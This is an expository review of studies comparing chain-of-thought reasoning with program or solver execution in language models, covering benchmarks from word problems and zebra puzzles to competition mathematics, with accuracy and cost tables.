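*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) first examined where chain-of-thought helps. A search of 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with immediate answers, in 1,218 experiments. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points in symbolic reasoning, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8 percent with chain-of-thought and 56.1 percent without it.

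Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern in their own experiments with 14 models and 20 datasets. They split the questions in MMLU, a test with exam questions from many subjects, by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. With Llama 3.1 70B, about a tenth of the questions fell in the group with an equals sign, and this group accounted for 94 percent of the gain from chain-of-thought. Its share of the gain was smaller for some other models, such as 58 percent for GPT-4o.

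Chain-of-thought thus helps mostly on problems that have a natural formal version, and those are also the problems that an interpreter or solver can handle. To find out which part of the work benefits, Sprague and colleagues compared five settings: an immediate answer, chain-of-thought, a formal plan followed by an immediate answer, a formal plan that the model works through in text, and a formal plan that a tool executes. The plan was a Python program for word problems and a set of logical formulas for logic problems. The results for GPT-4o mini, in percent, were:

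| Setting | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | ContextHub, deductive | ContextHub, abductive | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 32.8 | 12.3 | 44.3 | 59.2 | 64.0 |
| Chain-of-thought | 94.2 | 52.2 | 59.2 | 76.9 | 70.4 |
| Plan, immediate answer | 39.3 | 17.4 | 56.2 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| Plan, worked in text | 92.0 | 51.5 | 63.2 | 74.2 | 70.4 |
| Plan, executed by a tool | 90.5 | 70.4 | 90.7 | 74.7 | 62.6 |

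ContextHub consists of logic problems, some of which ask for a conclusion (deductive) and others for an explanation (abductive).

On the word problems, writing a program and then answering without working through it was little better than using no steps at all, as in PAL's test. When GPT-4o mini could work through its program in text, its score came within about 2 points of chain-of-thought on both GSM8K and GSM-Hard. Smaller models lost more accuracy by using code. Mistral 7B solved 56.2 percent of GSM8K with chain-of-thought and 45.0 percent by working through its own programs.

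Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought is a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver. It is universal because a model can write out steps for any question, even one with no agreed formal language, such as where on a river to hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. Their evidence that it is poor varies by dataset. In their full table of four models and five datasets, the tool beat chain-of-thought in 12 of the 20 combinations. It did so with all four models on GSM-Hard and on deductive ContextHub problems, but only with the weakest model on GSM8K and with none on FOLIO. It fell short on FOLIO partly because many of the formulas did not run (a quarter of GPT-4o mini's), and the evaluation replaced those answers with random guesses.

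Each setting also had its own prompt, so the program the model worked through in text may not have been the one the interpreter ran. Variation in program quality could explain some of the difference between the last two rows.

### One program, simulated and executed

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, removed this problem by using each program twice. They compared three conditions, which they call routes:

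| Route | What the model writes | Who works out the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Words | reasoning in ordinary language, with code forbidden | the model |
| Simulated code | a Python program, then a simulation of it in words | the model |
| Executed code | the same Python program | a Python interpreter |

The prompts for the first two rows are nearly identical, except that the second tells the model to write and simulate code. The third row reuses the simulated-code response, but software extracts the program and runs it. Going from words to simulated code therefore changes what the model writes, and going from simulated to executed code changes only whether the model or the software runs the program.

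The 40 tasks were all algorithmic, with a single correct answer that a computer can check. They included long arithmetic, sorting, graph problems and string matching. Tong and colleagues generated 1,113 problems and ran each one three times on six models: Codestral, Mixtral 8x22B, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The models answered correctly 17.21 percent of the time with words, 17.37 percent with simulated code and 48.84 percent with executed code. Simulated code scored 0.15 points higher than words before rounding, with a 95 percent confidence interval from -0.30 to +0.61, so on these tasks and with these models, writing code instead of words made practically no difference on average. Executed code scored 31.47 points higher than simulated code, with an interval from 29.20 to 33.71.

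The individual models showed the same pattern as the averages. Replacing words with simulated code changed accuracy by between -1.2 points (GPT-4o mini) and +0.8 points (Codestral). Running the program added between 23.5 points (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 36.9 points (Codestral).

### Where the 31 points come from

A model that simulates its program can make mistakes that an interpreter would not, but it can also notice that the program is faulty and still give the right answer. Tong and colleagues compare these two effects with a short formula.

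Let C be the event that running the program gives the correct answer, and ¬C the event that it does not, whether because the program is wrong or because it fails to run. Pr stands for probability. Two more quantities describe the simulation:

- e_C is the probability that the model's simulated answer is wrong when C holds, so it measures simulation errors on good programs.
- r is the probability that the simulated answer is right when C does not hold, so it measures how often the model recovers from a bad program.

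The risk R of a method is its probability of giving a wrong answer. Executed code is wrong exactly when C fails:

R(executed) = Pr(¬C)

Simulated code is wrong if the model bungles a good program or fails to recover from a bad one:

R(simulated) = Pr(C) · e_C + Pr(¬C) · (1 - r)

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels Pr(¬C) and leaves

R(simulated) - R(executed) = Pr(C) · e_C - Pr(¬C) · r

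Running the program is better whenever the model spoils good programs more often than it recovers from bad ones. In the experiment, the model spoiled a good program on 33.08 percent of all attempts and recovered from a bad one on 1.61 percent, a measured difference of 31.47 points.

These figures are enough to reconstruct every combination of outcomes, in percent of all attempts:

| | Simulated answer right | Simulated answer wrong | Total |
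|---|---|---|---|
| Executed answer right | 15.76 | 33.08 | 48.84 |
| Executed answer wrong | 1.61 | 49.55 | 51.16 |
| Total | 17.37 | 82.63 | 100 |

Dividing along the rows gives e_C = 33.08 / 48.84, or about 68 percent, so a model that had written a working program still got the answer wrong about two times out of three when it simulated the program. It also gives r = 1.61 / 51.16, or about 3 percent, so a model almost never reached the right answer after writing a program that didn't work. Tong and colleagues point out that even 3 percent overstates recovery in the strict sense, because a model may ignore its program and solve the problem directly.

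The formula holds by arithmetic for any model and any task, and it shows when running the code could do worse than simulating it. For example, a hypothetical model might write correct programs 80 percent of the time, make mistakes when simulating 5 percent of them, and still reach the right answer when simulating 30 percent of the incorrect ones. Running the code would then be worse by 2 points, because it would gain 0.80 × 5 = 4 points on the correct programs and lose 0.20 × 30 = 6 on the incorrect ones.

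Tong and colleagues call execution the bottleneck. This fairly describes the gap between simulated and executed code, but more than half of the answers from executed code were also wrong. Of the programs that failed, 70 percent ran and returned a wrong answer, while the rest had syntax errors, crashed or ran out of time.

### A theory in which code can't be worse

Tong and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that code is no worse than words as a medium for reasoning. They describe a piece of reasoning with two lists of numbers, B and U. B contains everything that determines the answer. For a problem solved by combining the answers to smaller subproblems, that would be the rule for combining them, the starting values and the final question. U contains the wording, such as the variable names in a program or the choice between "fill the table" and "reuse previous states" in a sentence.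 The correct answer Y depends only on B, apart from random noise ε:

Y = θ · B + ε

Code and words have the same B, and the wording differs by an extra term η:

U_words = U_code + η

The term η stands for all the additional ways of phrasing something in ordinary language. It averages out to zero whatever B and U_code are. In place of a language model that reads the reasoning and answers, the theory has a linear predictor a · B + v · U, where a and v are weights. Its average squared error comes to

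error = (a part that depends only on a) + vᵀ Σ v

where Σ, the covariance matrix of U, measures how much the wording varies. Since η adds variation and never removes any, the last term is at least as large for words as for code, whatever the weights.

For example, suppose the wording is a single number that has variance 1 in code. If η has variance 3, the wording of ordinary language has variance 4. A predictor that puts a weight of 0.5 on the wording has a penalty of 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 with code and 0.5² × 4 = 1 with ordinary language. A predictor that ignores the wording has no penalty in either case.

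The theory assumes most of its conclusion. Its disputed premises are that a program contains everything relevant in an explanation in words, and that the explanation adds only noise. The theory also leaves out how often a model gets B right in each medium, which may be where the media differ most, and it uses a linear formula that is very different from a language model. Tong and colleagues present the theory as a source of intuition and acknowledge that it may fail if code omits something relevant or if words carry a useful signal.

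A further experiment tested the idea on real models. Each model translated its own programs into ordinary language, then answered questions with the translated reasoning, its original reasoning in words, or no reasoning attached. With 1,000 questions per model, there was no significant difference between translated and original reasoning. In a more detailed test with Claude Haiku 4.5, however, translated reasoning did worse than the original in every version. The original reasoning led to 55.7 percent correct answers, the question alone to 32.7 percent, and translated reasoning to between 42.4 and 50.0 percent, depending on how many examples the translator had seen. The translation may have been clumsy, or the programs may have lacked something that the original reasoning contained.

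Words can also mislead a model systematically, which the theory excludes by assuming that η averages out. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied tasks whose stated rules contradict familiar physics. When the rules were written as descriptive text, models kept falling back on the physics they knew, and larger models could be more prone to this. Writing the rules as executable code reversed the trend. The method also included fine-tuning on pairs of contradictory examples, so the format may not explain the whole improvement, but the choice between code and words still seems to matter a good deal here.

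### Low scores and stronger models

Tong and colleagues' main result is an average over tasks on which most answers were wrong, and results differed greatly between groups of tasks. The groups below follow their classification of tasks by how computing time grows with problem size. Figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Tasks | Problems | Words | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
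| Arithmetic (3 tasks) | 180 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
| NP-hard problems (6) | 360 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |
| Quadratic time (16) | 297 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
| Linear time (4) | 135 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Binary search (1) | 35 | 22.4 | 28.6 | 32.9 |
| Other sorting, scheduling and graph tasks (10) | 106 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On ten of the 40 tasks, every route scored zero, including the interpreter. The expected answers may have been in a different format from the ones the programs returned. Bad programs are an unlikely explanation, since these tasks include sorting, which Python can do with one built-in command. Whatever the reason, these tasks can't reveal a difference between the routes. The linear-time tasks are almost as uninformative, because both text routes score close to zero on them. The arithmetic tasks are better evidence because the models had room to do better or worse, and simulated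 code still scored only 1 point higher than reasoning in words.

Arithmetic and NP-hard problems make up about half of the test and account for roughly three quarters of executed code's lead. The NP-hard problems, which have no known fast general method, include finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Some of the tasks were integer programs, which ask for the best whole-number solution under a list of constraints, and the interpreter had access to PuLP, a Python library for solving them. A program can state the constraints and leave the search to the library. A model simulating such a program can't trace the search, because the search steps aren't in the program, so it has to solve the problem itself. Where programs used PuLP this way, the library took over some of the planning as well as the execution, much as the solver does in SATLM.

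None of the six models was a frontier model. Tong and colleagues also ran a smaller test, with up to 350 problems per route, on two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and on additional models trained for coding. The table gives the reported percentages, with the number of correct answers in brackets.

| Model | Words | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 (149) | 41.4 (145) | 54.0 (175) |
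| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7 (174) | 73.4 (116) | 77.5 (107) |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 47.7 (167) | 47.7 (167) | 56.0 (159) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30.2 (104) | 26.9 (94) | 56.2 (168) |

Tong and colleagues read this as broad confirmation with smaller margins. The percentages are hard to compare, though, because they leave out some of the problems, apparently those where the software found no readable answer. For Claude Opus 4.6, they cover 330 problems in words, 158 with simulated code and only 138 with executed code. Counting the missing answers as wrong would put words ahead, with 49.7 percent against 30.6 percent for executed code. But a response in the wrong format is little evidence about reasoning, and leaving those responses out may leave an easier set of problems, so the Opus row can't support a conclusion either way. With Grok Code Fast 1, executed code also loses its lead if missing answers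 count as wrong.

The figures for GPT-5.4 are more reliable because both text routes cover all 350 problems. Words and simulated code differ by four problems, so the choice between them seems to matter little for this stronger model too. Executed code beats simulated code by 12.6 points as reported, or by 8.6 points if missing answers count as wrong, compared with more than 31 points in the main experiment. A stronger model probably makes fewer mistakes when it simulates a good program, which lowers e_C.

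Training can lower e_C too. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), models first learned from step-by-step accounts of real program runs, written in ordinary language, and then used reinforcement learning to practice predicting what programs return. When a model used these predictions to check its own candidate solutions, the correctness of its code improved by up to 5.5 percent. Part of the motivation is that running programs at scale requires sandboxes and the right software packages, and a single run of MLE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, can take up to nine hours.

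### Why constraints helped in 2023 and code did not in 2026

In Ye and colleagues' experiment, formal constraints raised accuracy by 8 points on GSM-SYS even when the model solved them itself. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, Python programs raised accuracy by 0.15 points. These results don't contradict each other because they concern different kinds of formal language.

A Python program that sorts a list contains the same plan as an explanation in words of how to sort it. The model has to think of the method before it can write either one, so switching from words to Python saves no planning. If the model first writes the problem as constraints, as in the pens and notebooks problem, it can leave the planning until it has a pair of equations to work from instead of a paragraph of text.

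The tasks differ in the same way. A question about a graph algorithm usually specifies what to compute, and the difficulty is in carrying out many steps without a mistake. GSM-SYS questions involve few steps, but the model has to work out which ones. Ye and colleagues' results on ordinary GSM8K questions fit this explanation. The order of the steps in those questions is mostly obvious, and the constraints added only half a point.

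The advantage of constraints may also have shrunk as models improved. In Sprague and colleagues' experiments on three sets of logic problems, the formal plan was declarative, consisting of logical formulas. Averaged over their four models, solving those formulas in text instead of using ordinary chain-of-thought changed accuracy by -0.7 points on deductive ContextHub problems, +4.4 on abductive ones and +0.1 on FOLIO. Most of the 4.4 points came from Mistral 7B, the weakest model. Codex in 2022 may have needed prompting to write down the conditions first, while later models often set up equations in their chain-of-thought without it.

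That last explanation is a guess, because the experiments differ in their models, tasks and prompts. Tong and colleagues did not include a route with constraints, and none of these studies tested a recent model on systems of equations under all the conditions that Ye and colleagues used with Codex.

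## On which problems does execution still beat plain chain-of-thought?

Tong and colleagues' results varied so widely between groups of tasks that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. In 2022 and 2023, programs and solvers beat chain-of-thought on most of the problems researchers tried. With newer models, the outcome depends on the kind of problem and on whether the model can reason at length in text.

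### Search and unstated knowledge

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, compared chain-of-thought with programs on five sets of problems, using OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024. Three of the sets, GSM8K, GSM-Hard and GSM-Reversed, are word problems. GSM-Hard uses larger numbers than GSM8K, and GSM-Reversed gives the answer to a problem and asks for one of its original numbers, so the model has to work backward. ZebraLogic contains 1,000 zebra puzzles with two to six houses and two to six features. EntailmentBank gives facts in ordinary sentences and asks for a chain of steps that leads from them to a hypothesis.

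To solve problems with programs, GPT-4o wrote either Python or Prolog, a logic programming language. The Python programs used SymPy for word problems and the python-constraint package for puzzles. If a program had a syntax error, GPT-4o could try again, for up to ten attempts. Some prompts contained only an instruction, and others added one worked example in a declarative style, with each sentence of the problem copied into a comment above its formal version. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

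| Problems | Chain-of-thought | Python, no example | Python, one example | Prolog, no example | Prolog, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Reversed | 90.3 | 87.6 | 87.5 | 76.2 | 87.8 |
| GSM-Hard | 69.1 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 71.3 | 78.0 |
| ZebraLogic, easy | 77.9 | 69.7 | 96.4 | 64.6 | 96.8 |
| ZebraLogic, hard | 8.9 | 26.5 | 62.1 | 15.0 | 44.0 |

GPT-4o solved 94.6 percent of the original GSM8K problems with chain-of-thought and 87.7 percent when it wrote Python without an example. In 2022, PAL beat chain-of-thought by 6.4 points on the same questions. GPT-4o rarely makes mistakes in simple arithmetic, so the interpreter has few errors to prevent, but the model can still translate a problem into code incorrectly.

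Programs still beat chain-of-thought on GSM-Hard, but by much less than the 38 points PAL had with Codex. The best result, 78.0 percent with Prolog, benefited from repeated attempts. With a single attempt, the same prompt reached 73 percent, which cuts the lead from 9 points to about 4. Since GSM-Hard's reference answers slightly favor programs, a lead of that size is weak evidence that execution helps.

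The gap on hard zebra puzzles is far too large for that explanation. GPT-4o solved 8.9 percent of them in text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then first on the public ranking, solved 12.4 percent. He and Wang observed that in text the model tends to apply one deduction after another and rarely tries a value, follows its consequences and retracts it. Larger puzzles require this kind of backtracking, which the constraint package does automatically.

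The worked example also raised the share of hard puzzles that GPT-4o solved with Python from 26.5 to 62.1 percent. Without it, the model tended to write imperative programs that skipped reasoning steps. On the easy puzzles, Python without the example did worse than chain-of-thought.

Programs also lost accuracy as the puzzles grew. With Python and one example, GPT-4o solved 75 percent of the puzzles with four houses and four features, and 12.5 percent of those with six of each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning in text, solved 10 percent of the smaller puzzles and none of the larger ones. Prolog solved at least 65 percent of the puzzles at every size with up to 8 million possible arrangements, and none at any size with more than 190 million. Translation errors are unlikely to cause such an abrupt drop. The Prolog programs probably tried arrangements more or less one by one and ran out of time.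 Skaisgiris and colleagues saw a much smaller decline with a more efficient solver, so part of the drop here comes from the choice of solver.

The result reversed on EntailmentBank, where chain-of-thought got 81.8 percent and Prolog 27.4. He and Wang attribute this mainly to knowledge that the sentences leave unstated. Suppose one fact is that the amount of carbon dioxide in the air falls when plants absorb it, and the hypothesis is that a new forest lowers carbon dioxide levels. A reader fills in that a forest consists of plants, and that a falling amount and a lower level are the same thing. A model reasoning in text can also use these links, often without writing them out. A solver has only the formulas, so the proof fails unless the program contains a rule for each link.

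Execution therefore helps more when a problem requires search and less when it depends on unstated knowledge. Adding a house to a zebra puzzle multiplies the number of arrangements but adds only a few clues, so the reasoning gets much harder and the translation only a little longer. Unstated knowledge barely hinders a model that reasons in text, but it makes a complete translation much harder to write. Zebra puzzles also have an unstated rule, that no two houses share a feature, but it is the same in every puzzle, so one example in the prompt is enough to teach it. The missing links in EntailmentBank, however, differ from question to question.

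The 54-point gap on EntailmentBank probably exaggerates the difference, because the only program format He and Wang tested there was Prolog without an example, the weakest of the four formats in every row of the table above. The direction of the gap agrees with Sprague and colleagues' results on FOLIO.

A weak model gains from execution even on easy problems. CodeLlama-13B, a small open model for Python from 2023, solved 22.1 percent of GSM8K in text and 38.9 percent by writing programs. Its Python programs solved 20.0 percent of the hard zebra puzzles, more than twice the share GPT-4o solved in text.

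### Word problems with new names and numbers

Programs could still be worth using on easy problems if they made a model more reliable. GSM-Symbolic consists of GSM8K questions with changed names and numbers, which helps show whether a model has merely learned the originals. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, on 1,000 of these questions and the original of each. The model used three methods: chain-of-thought, a single PAL program, and step-by-step coding, where it writes code for one step and sees the result before writing the next. The last two columns count the problems whose result changed between the original and the modified version.

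| Method | Original (%) | Modified (%) | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 97.9 | 96.6 | 18 | 5 |
| PAL | 97.2 | 95.5 | 31 | 14 |
| Step-by-step coding | 96.4 | 95.0 | 25 | 11 |

PAL came last, although Kutakh had expected it to be the most robust method. The differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.096), and the test is questionable. It treats the three methods as separate samples although they solved the same problems, and the same original question appeared as many as eleven times among the 1,000. The safest reading is that the three methods performed about equally and that running code brought no gain on this kind of problem.

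One question shows why an interpreter doesn't help. Mike has three pen pals left, each of whom sends him two five-page letters a week. He answers each letter with one of the same length and takes six minutes per page, so he writes for three hours a week. Step-by-step coding gave six hours all eight times the original question came up, apparently because the model counted the letters he receives as well as those he writes, a mistake that running the code at each step couldn't correct. Chain-of-thought and PAL got the question right every time.

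Kutakh suggests that an interpreter adds nothing on school arithmetic because Haiku 4.5 already does it reliably, and that code is still sensitive to misreadings. Results on GSM-Plus, an older benchmark that Kutakh cites, are consistent with this. When only the numbers changed, accuracy fell by 11.8 percent for program-based models and 14.0 percent for chain-of-thought. When the questions contained irrelevant information, it fell by 40.6 to 43.9 percent for programs and 31.8 to 39.4 percent for chain-of-thought.

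### Deduction up to seventeen steps

Logic-LM focused on deduction from stated facts and rules. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) repeated the comparison between chain-of-thought and a solver in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*. They tested four models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5) on ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and the LogicalDeduction puzzles.

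With chain-of-thought, the model was told to think step by step and gave one answer. With the solver, it saw three examples and wrote one formal version of the problem, which the solver ran once. If the formulas were invalid, the system picked an answer at random. Neither method used repairs or voting among several answers, so any gain would have to come from the solver itself.

The solver made almost no difference. Both methods scored 100 percent on PrOntoQA with every model. The solver raised scores by 0.1 to 2.2 points on ProofWriter and lowered them by 0.3 to 1.0 points on LogicalDeduction. Chain-of-thought already scored at least 96 percent in every case, so these datasets can no longer distinguish the two methods.

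Wang and colleagues then generated harder problems by computer. For each one, they built a proof of a chosen length in formal logic, added distracting facts and rules, and had a language model turn the result into a story. The tested model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or uncertain. They don't name this model in the main account of the test, but their error analysis concerns GPT-5. The figures are percentages of correct answers, apparently on 300 problems at each length.

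| Steps in the proof | Chain-of-thought | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| 3–5 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| 6–9 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| 10–13 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| 14–17 | 59.3 | 73.7 |

The solver and chain-of-thought have similar accuracy on proofs of up to five steps, the longest in ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, but the solver does better on longer ones. At the greatest depth, the solver's accuracy had fallen from 96.0 to 73.7 percent and chain-of-thought's from 95.3 to 59.3 percent, so the solver kept 76.7 percent of its initial accuracy and chain-of-thought kept 62.2 percent.

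Accuracy varied widely by type of answer, which the averages don't show. On the longest proofs, chain-of-thought was right on 94 percent of the questions whose answer was "uncertain", but on only 43 percent of those whose answer was "true" and 29 percent of those whose answer was "false". The solver scored 98, 58 and 56 percent respectively. Proving a statement true or false requires every link in the chain, so if the reasoning loses one, the statement looks uncertain. The same thing happens in translation when the model gives one property two different names, since the solver can't connect them. Wang and colleagues found that the model had more trouble defining and reusing its predicates consistently as the proofs got longer, which is why accuracy with the solver also declines, although the solver never makes an invalid deduction.

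They regard the solver's lead as an upper bound, because problems that started out as formal logic may be easier to translate back into it than problems people wrote. However, as a quality check, they discarded problems on which a language model's direct answer differed from the solver's. This probably removed some problems that are hard to solve in text, which may have reduced the lead. It is unclear which effect is larger.

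Irrelevant information affected accuracy less than proof depth did. On proofs of six to nine steps, raising the share of distracting rules and facts to its maximum lowered chain-of-thought accuracy from 83.0 to 77.0 percent and solver accuracy from 86.7 to 83.7 percent. Adding facts about other people had no consistent effect on either.

Smaller models had very uneven results with the solver on the three standard datasets. Qwen3-32B gained between 2 and 10 points. Gemma 3 27B gained 8 on ProofWriter but lost 8 on LogicalDeduction and 9 on PrOntoQA. GPT-5-nano scored 98.8 percent on ProofWriter in text but 45.0 percent with the solver, not far above the roughly one third expected from random guessing.

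### Scheduling problems and reasoning models

In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) found that a solver does not always beat plain chain-of-thought on problems that require searching through many combinations, contrary to what He and Wang's puzzles suggest. They used ZebraLogic and three everyday tasks from NaturalPlan: finding a time for a meeting, planning a trip through several cities with limited direct flights, and arranging visits to friends around a city. They drew 100 problems from each and counted an answer as correct only if it met every hand-annotated condition.

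The study tested four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, and OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5) and two other models (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B). Each model either solved the problem directly or wrote a program, in ordinary Python or with the solver Z3. If the program crashed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times.

Solving directly beat writing a program in 12 of 16 model-dataset combinations with reasoning models and 4 of 8 with other models. The total is 16 of 24, although the abstract gives 15. Programs did worst on trip planning, where direct solving consistently beat them. On arranging visits, programs did better with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Python beat Z3 in 15 of the 24 combinations, even though Z3 is built for constraints.

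The scaling results are more surprising. In 10 of the 12 combinations that Amonkar and colleagues examined, Python programs with revision were less than half as accurate on the fifth of problems with the most conditions as on the fifth with the fewest. A model that only translates should cope much better with large problems, because the list of conditions grows only in proportion to the problem's text, while the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the problem's size.

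Even a small translation error rate is enough to cancel much of the solver's advantage on long problems. If a model translates each condition correctly 98 percent of the time, and the plan is right only when every condition is, then a plan with 10 conditions is right 82 percent of the time and a plan with 35 is right 49 percent of the time. The real decline could be gentler, because some wrong conditions don't affect the answer.

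The conflict with He and Wang comes mostly from differences between the models. GPT-4o doesn't reason at length before it answers, and it solved hardly any hard zebra puzzles in text. Reasoning models can try a value, find a contradiction and go back, which is how o3-mini solved most zebra puzzles in plain text. In the Reality Check experiment, the models not trained to reason this way split evenly between the two methods.

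The prompts also differed. Amonkar and colleagues showed the models only the answer format, with no example program, whereas He and Wang got their best results by giving GPT-4o an example of declarative code. Over all zebra puzzles, that example raised GPT-4o's accuracy in Python from 38.1 to 71.7 percent. A reasoning model given a good example might do better than those in the Reality Check experiment. Those models also often tried to solve the problem themselves when asked to formalize it, which can make the program worse.

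Tasks like trip planning are harder to translate than zebra puzzles because their conditions come in more varied forms. For instance, a flight day counts toward the stay in both cities. A zebra puzzle clue such as "the doctor lives next to the person who drinks tea" always becomes the same kind of formula.

### Newer models on hard combinatorial problems

If reasoning models can search in text, execution should help only where the search gets too long for them. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such problems. It generates 39 types of combinatorial problem at chosen sizes, such as placing queens on a board, scheduling golfers into groups or coloring the points of a network. A model must either produce an arrangement that meets all conditions or state that none exists, and a solver checks the answer. Of the 329 problems, 30.7 percent have no solution, so a model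 that always replied "impossible" would get that score.

Twelve models answered once without tools and once with a Python sandbox that included SAT and SMT solvers. They could use the sandbox for up to eight rounds. For eight of these models, all tested in spring 2026, the table gives the percentage of problems solved and the number of text answers that failed because they hit the length limit.

| Model | Text | With Python | Text answers cut off |
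|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 80.9 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 77.5 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 70.5 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 | 72.9 | 31 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1 | 66.6 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.4 | 66.3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5 | 41.3 | 135 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.5 | 36.5 | 0 |

The limit of 16,384 tokens distorts some of these comparisons. If all 55 of the GPT-5.5 text answers that it cut off had been correct, the model would have scored 83.6 percent in text, more than it did with Python. On the same assumption, Opus 4.7 would have reached 81.5 percent. Surely not all of the cut-off answers would have been correct, but the true gain from Python for these two models could be much smaller than the gain shown in the table.

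Sonnet 4.6 has the largest gain, 52 points, and the limit explains little of it. Pati and colleagues ran this model without extended thinking, and it often recognized that a solution existed but gave an arrangement that broke one of the conditions. Its gain therefore measures what Python adds to a model that hardly reasons in text, which is closer to GPT-4o's situation.

Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.6-Plus give the cleanest comparison, because both reasoned at length and the limit cut off only one answer from each. Python added 8.5 points for Grok and 18.9 for Qwen. Execution therefore still helped reasoning models in 2026 on problems that need a lot of search, though by less than the 28-point average across six frontier models.

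The benefit of execution also depends on how the problems were selected. Pati and colleagues kept a problem only if at least one of those six frontier models had failed it. On an easier set of 266 problems, Python raised GPT-5.5's score only from 87.6 to 91.7 percent and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 82.7 to 71.8 percent. The last two rows of the table suggest that a sandbox does little for a model that doesn't use it well.

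Much of the gain also came late in the eight rounds. Sonnet 4.6's score drops from 70.5 to 33.7 percent if only answers submitted within the first four rounds count. Models rarely solved a problem with one solver call. They usually wrote, ran and corrected several programs. About half of GPT-5.5's programs and 60 percent of Sonnet's used no solver and looped through possibilities one by one.

### Competition mathematics

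Reasoning models already solve most problems in some competitions using text alone. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* that Alibaba's open Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 94.2 percent without tools on AIME 2025, a 30-question American contest. They created TRICE-4B and TRICE-30B by further training two smaller Qwen3 reasoning models to alternate text with Python and read each result before continuing. They tested both models on five competition sets, with and without Python, using eight attempts per question.

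| Benchmark | 4B, text | 4B, Python | 30B, text | 30B, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 79.2 | 96.7 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 71.3 | 86.7 | 81.7 | 92.5 |
| BeyondAIME | 58.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 61.0 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 80.3 |
| APEX 2025 | 5.6 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

HMMT is a student tournament run by Harvard and MIT, and the last two sets draw on olympiad problems. The larger model's 10-point gain on AIME amounts to three questions, but the gains on the other sets are about as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On BeyondAIME, two bigger models working in text, Qwen3-235B (71.8 percent) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (76.8 percent), still scored below TRICE-30B with Python.

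Arithmetic accounts for only part of execution's advantage. Cheng and colleagues had another model label the purpose of the code in each solved problem, and exploration was more common than exact calculation. A program might work out small cases to reveal a pattern, or list every configuration of some object. They found that Python helps most with problems whose difficulty is computational, and less with those that require a conceptual insight. That matches the results on zebra puzzles and combinatorial problems, where execution also helped by doing the search.

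The advantage of execution depends on training. When Cheng and colleagues offered Python to the original Qwen3-30B-Thinking, it made almost no calls, and its accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 66.0 to 58.0 percent. Just having the tool in the prompt seems to have disrupted its reasoning. Models that do call Python may also gain little from it. In one case in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Qwen3-235B-Thinking used Python to confirm what it had already worked out in text.

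In *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026), models that reasoned at length without tools beat models that used tools without reasoning at length, and models that did both performed best.

### Tokens and cost

A short program can replace a long passage of working, so execution may save tokens even where it doesn't raise accuracy. Pati and colleagues recorded each model's output per problem and the provider's charge in US dollars.

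| Model | Tokens written, text | Tokens written, Python | Cost, text | Cost, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9,119 | 4,030 | 0.282 | 0.151 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16,732 | 4,547 | 0.425 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4,259 | 5,702 | 0.067 | 0.174 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11,504 | 8,831 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Grok 4.20 | 20,991 | 9,897 | 0.068 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 51,783 | 9,442 | 0.101 | 0.027 |

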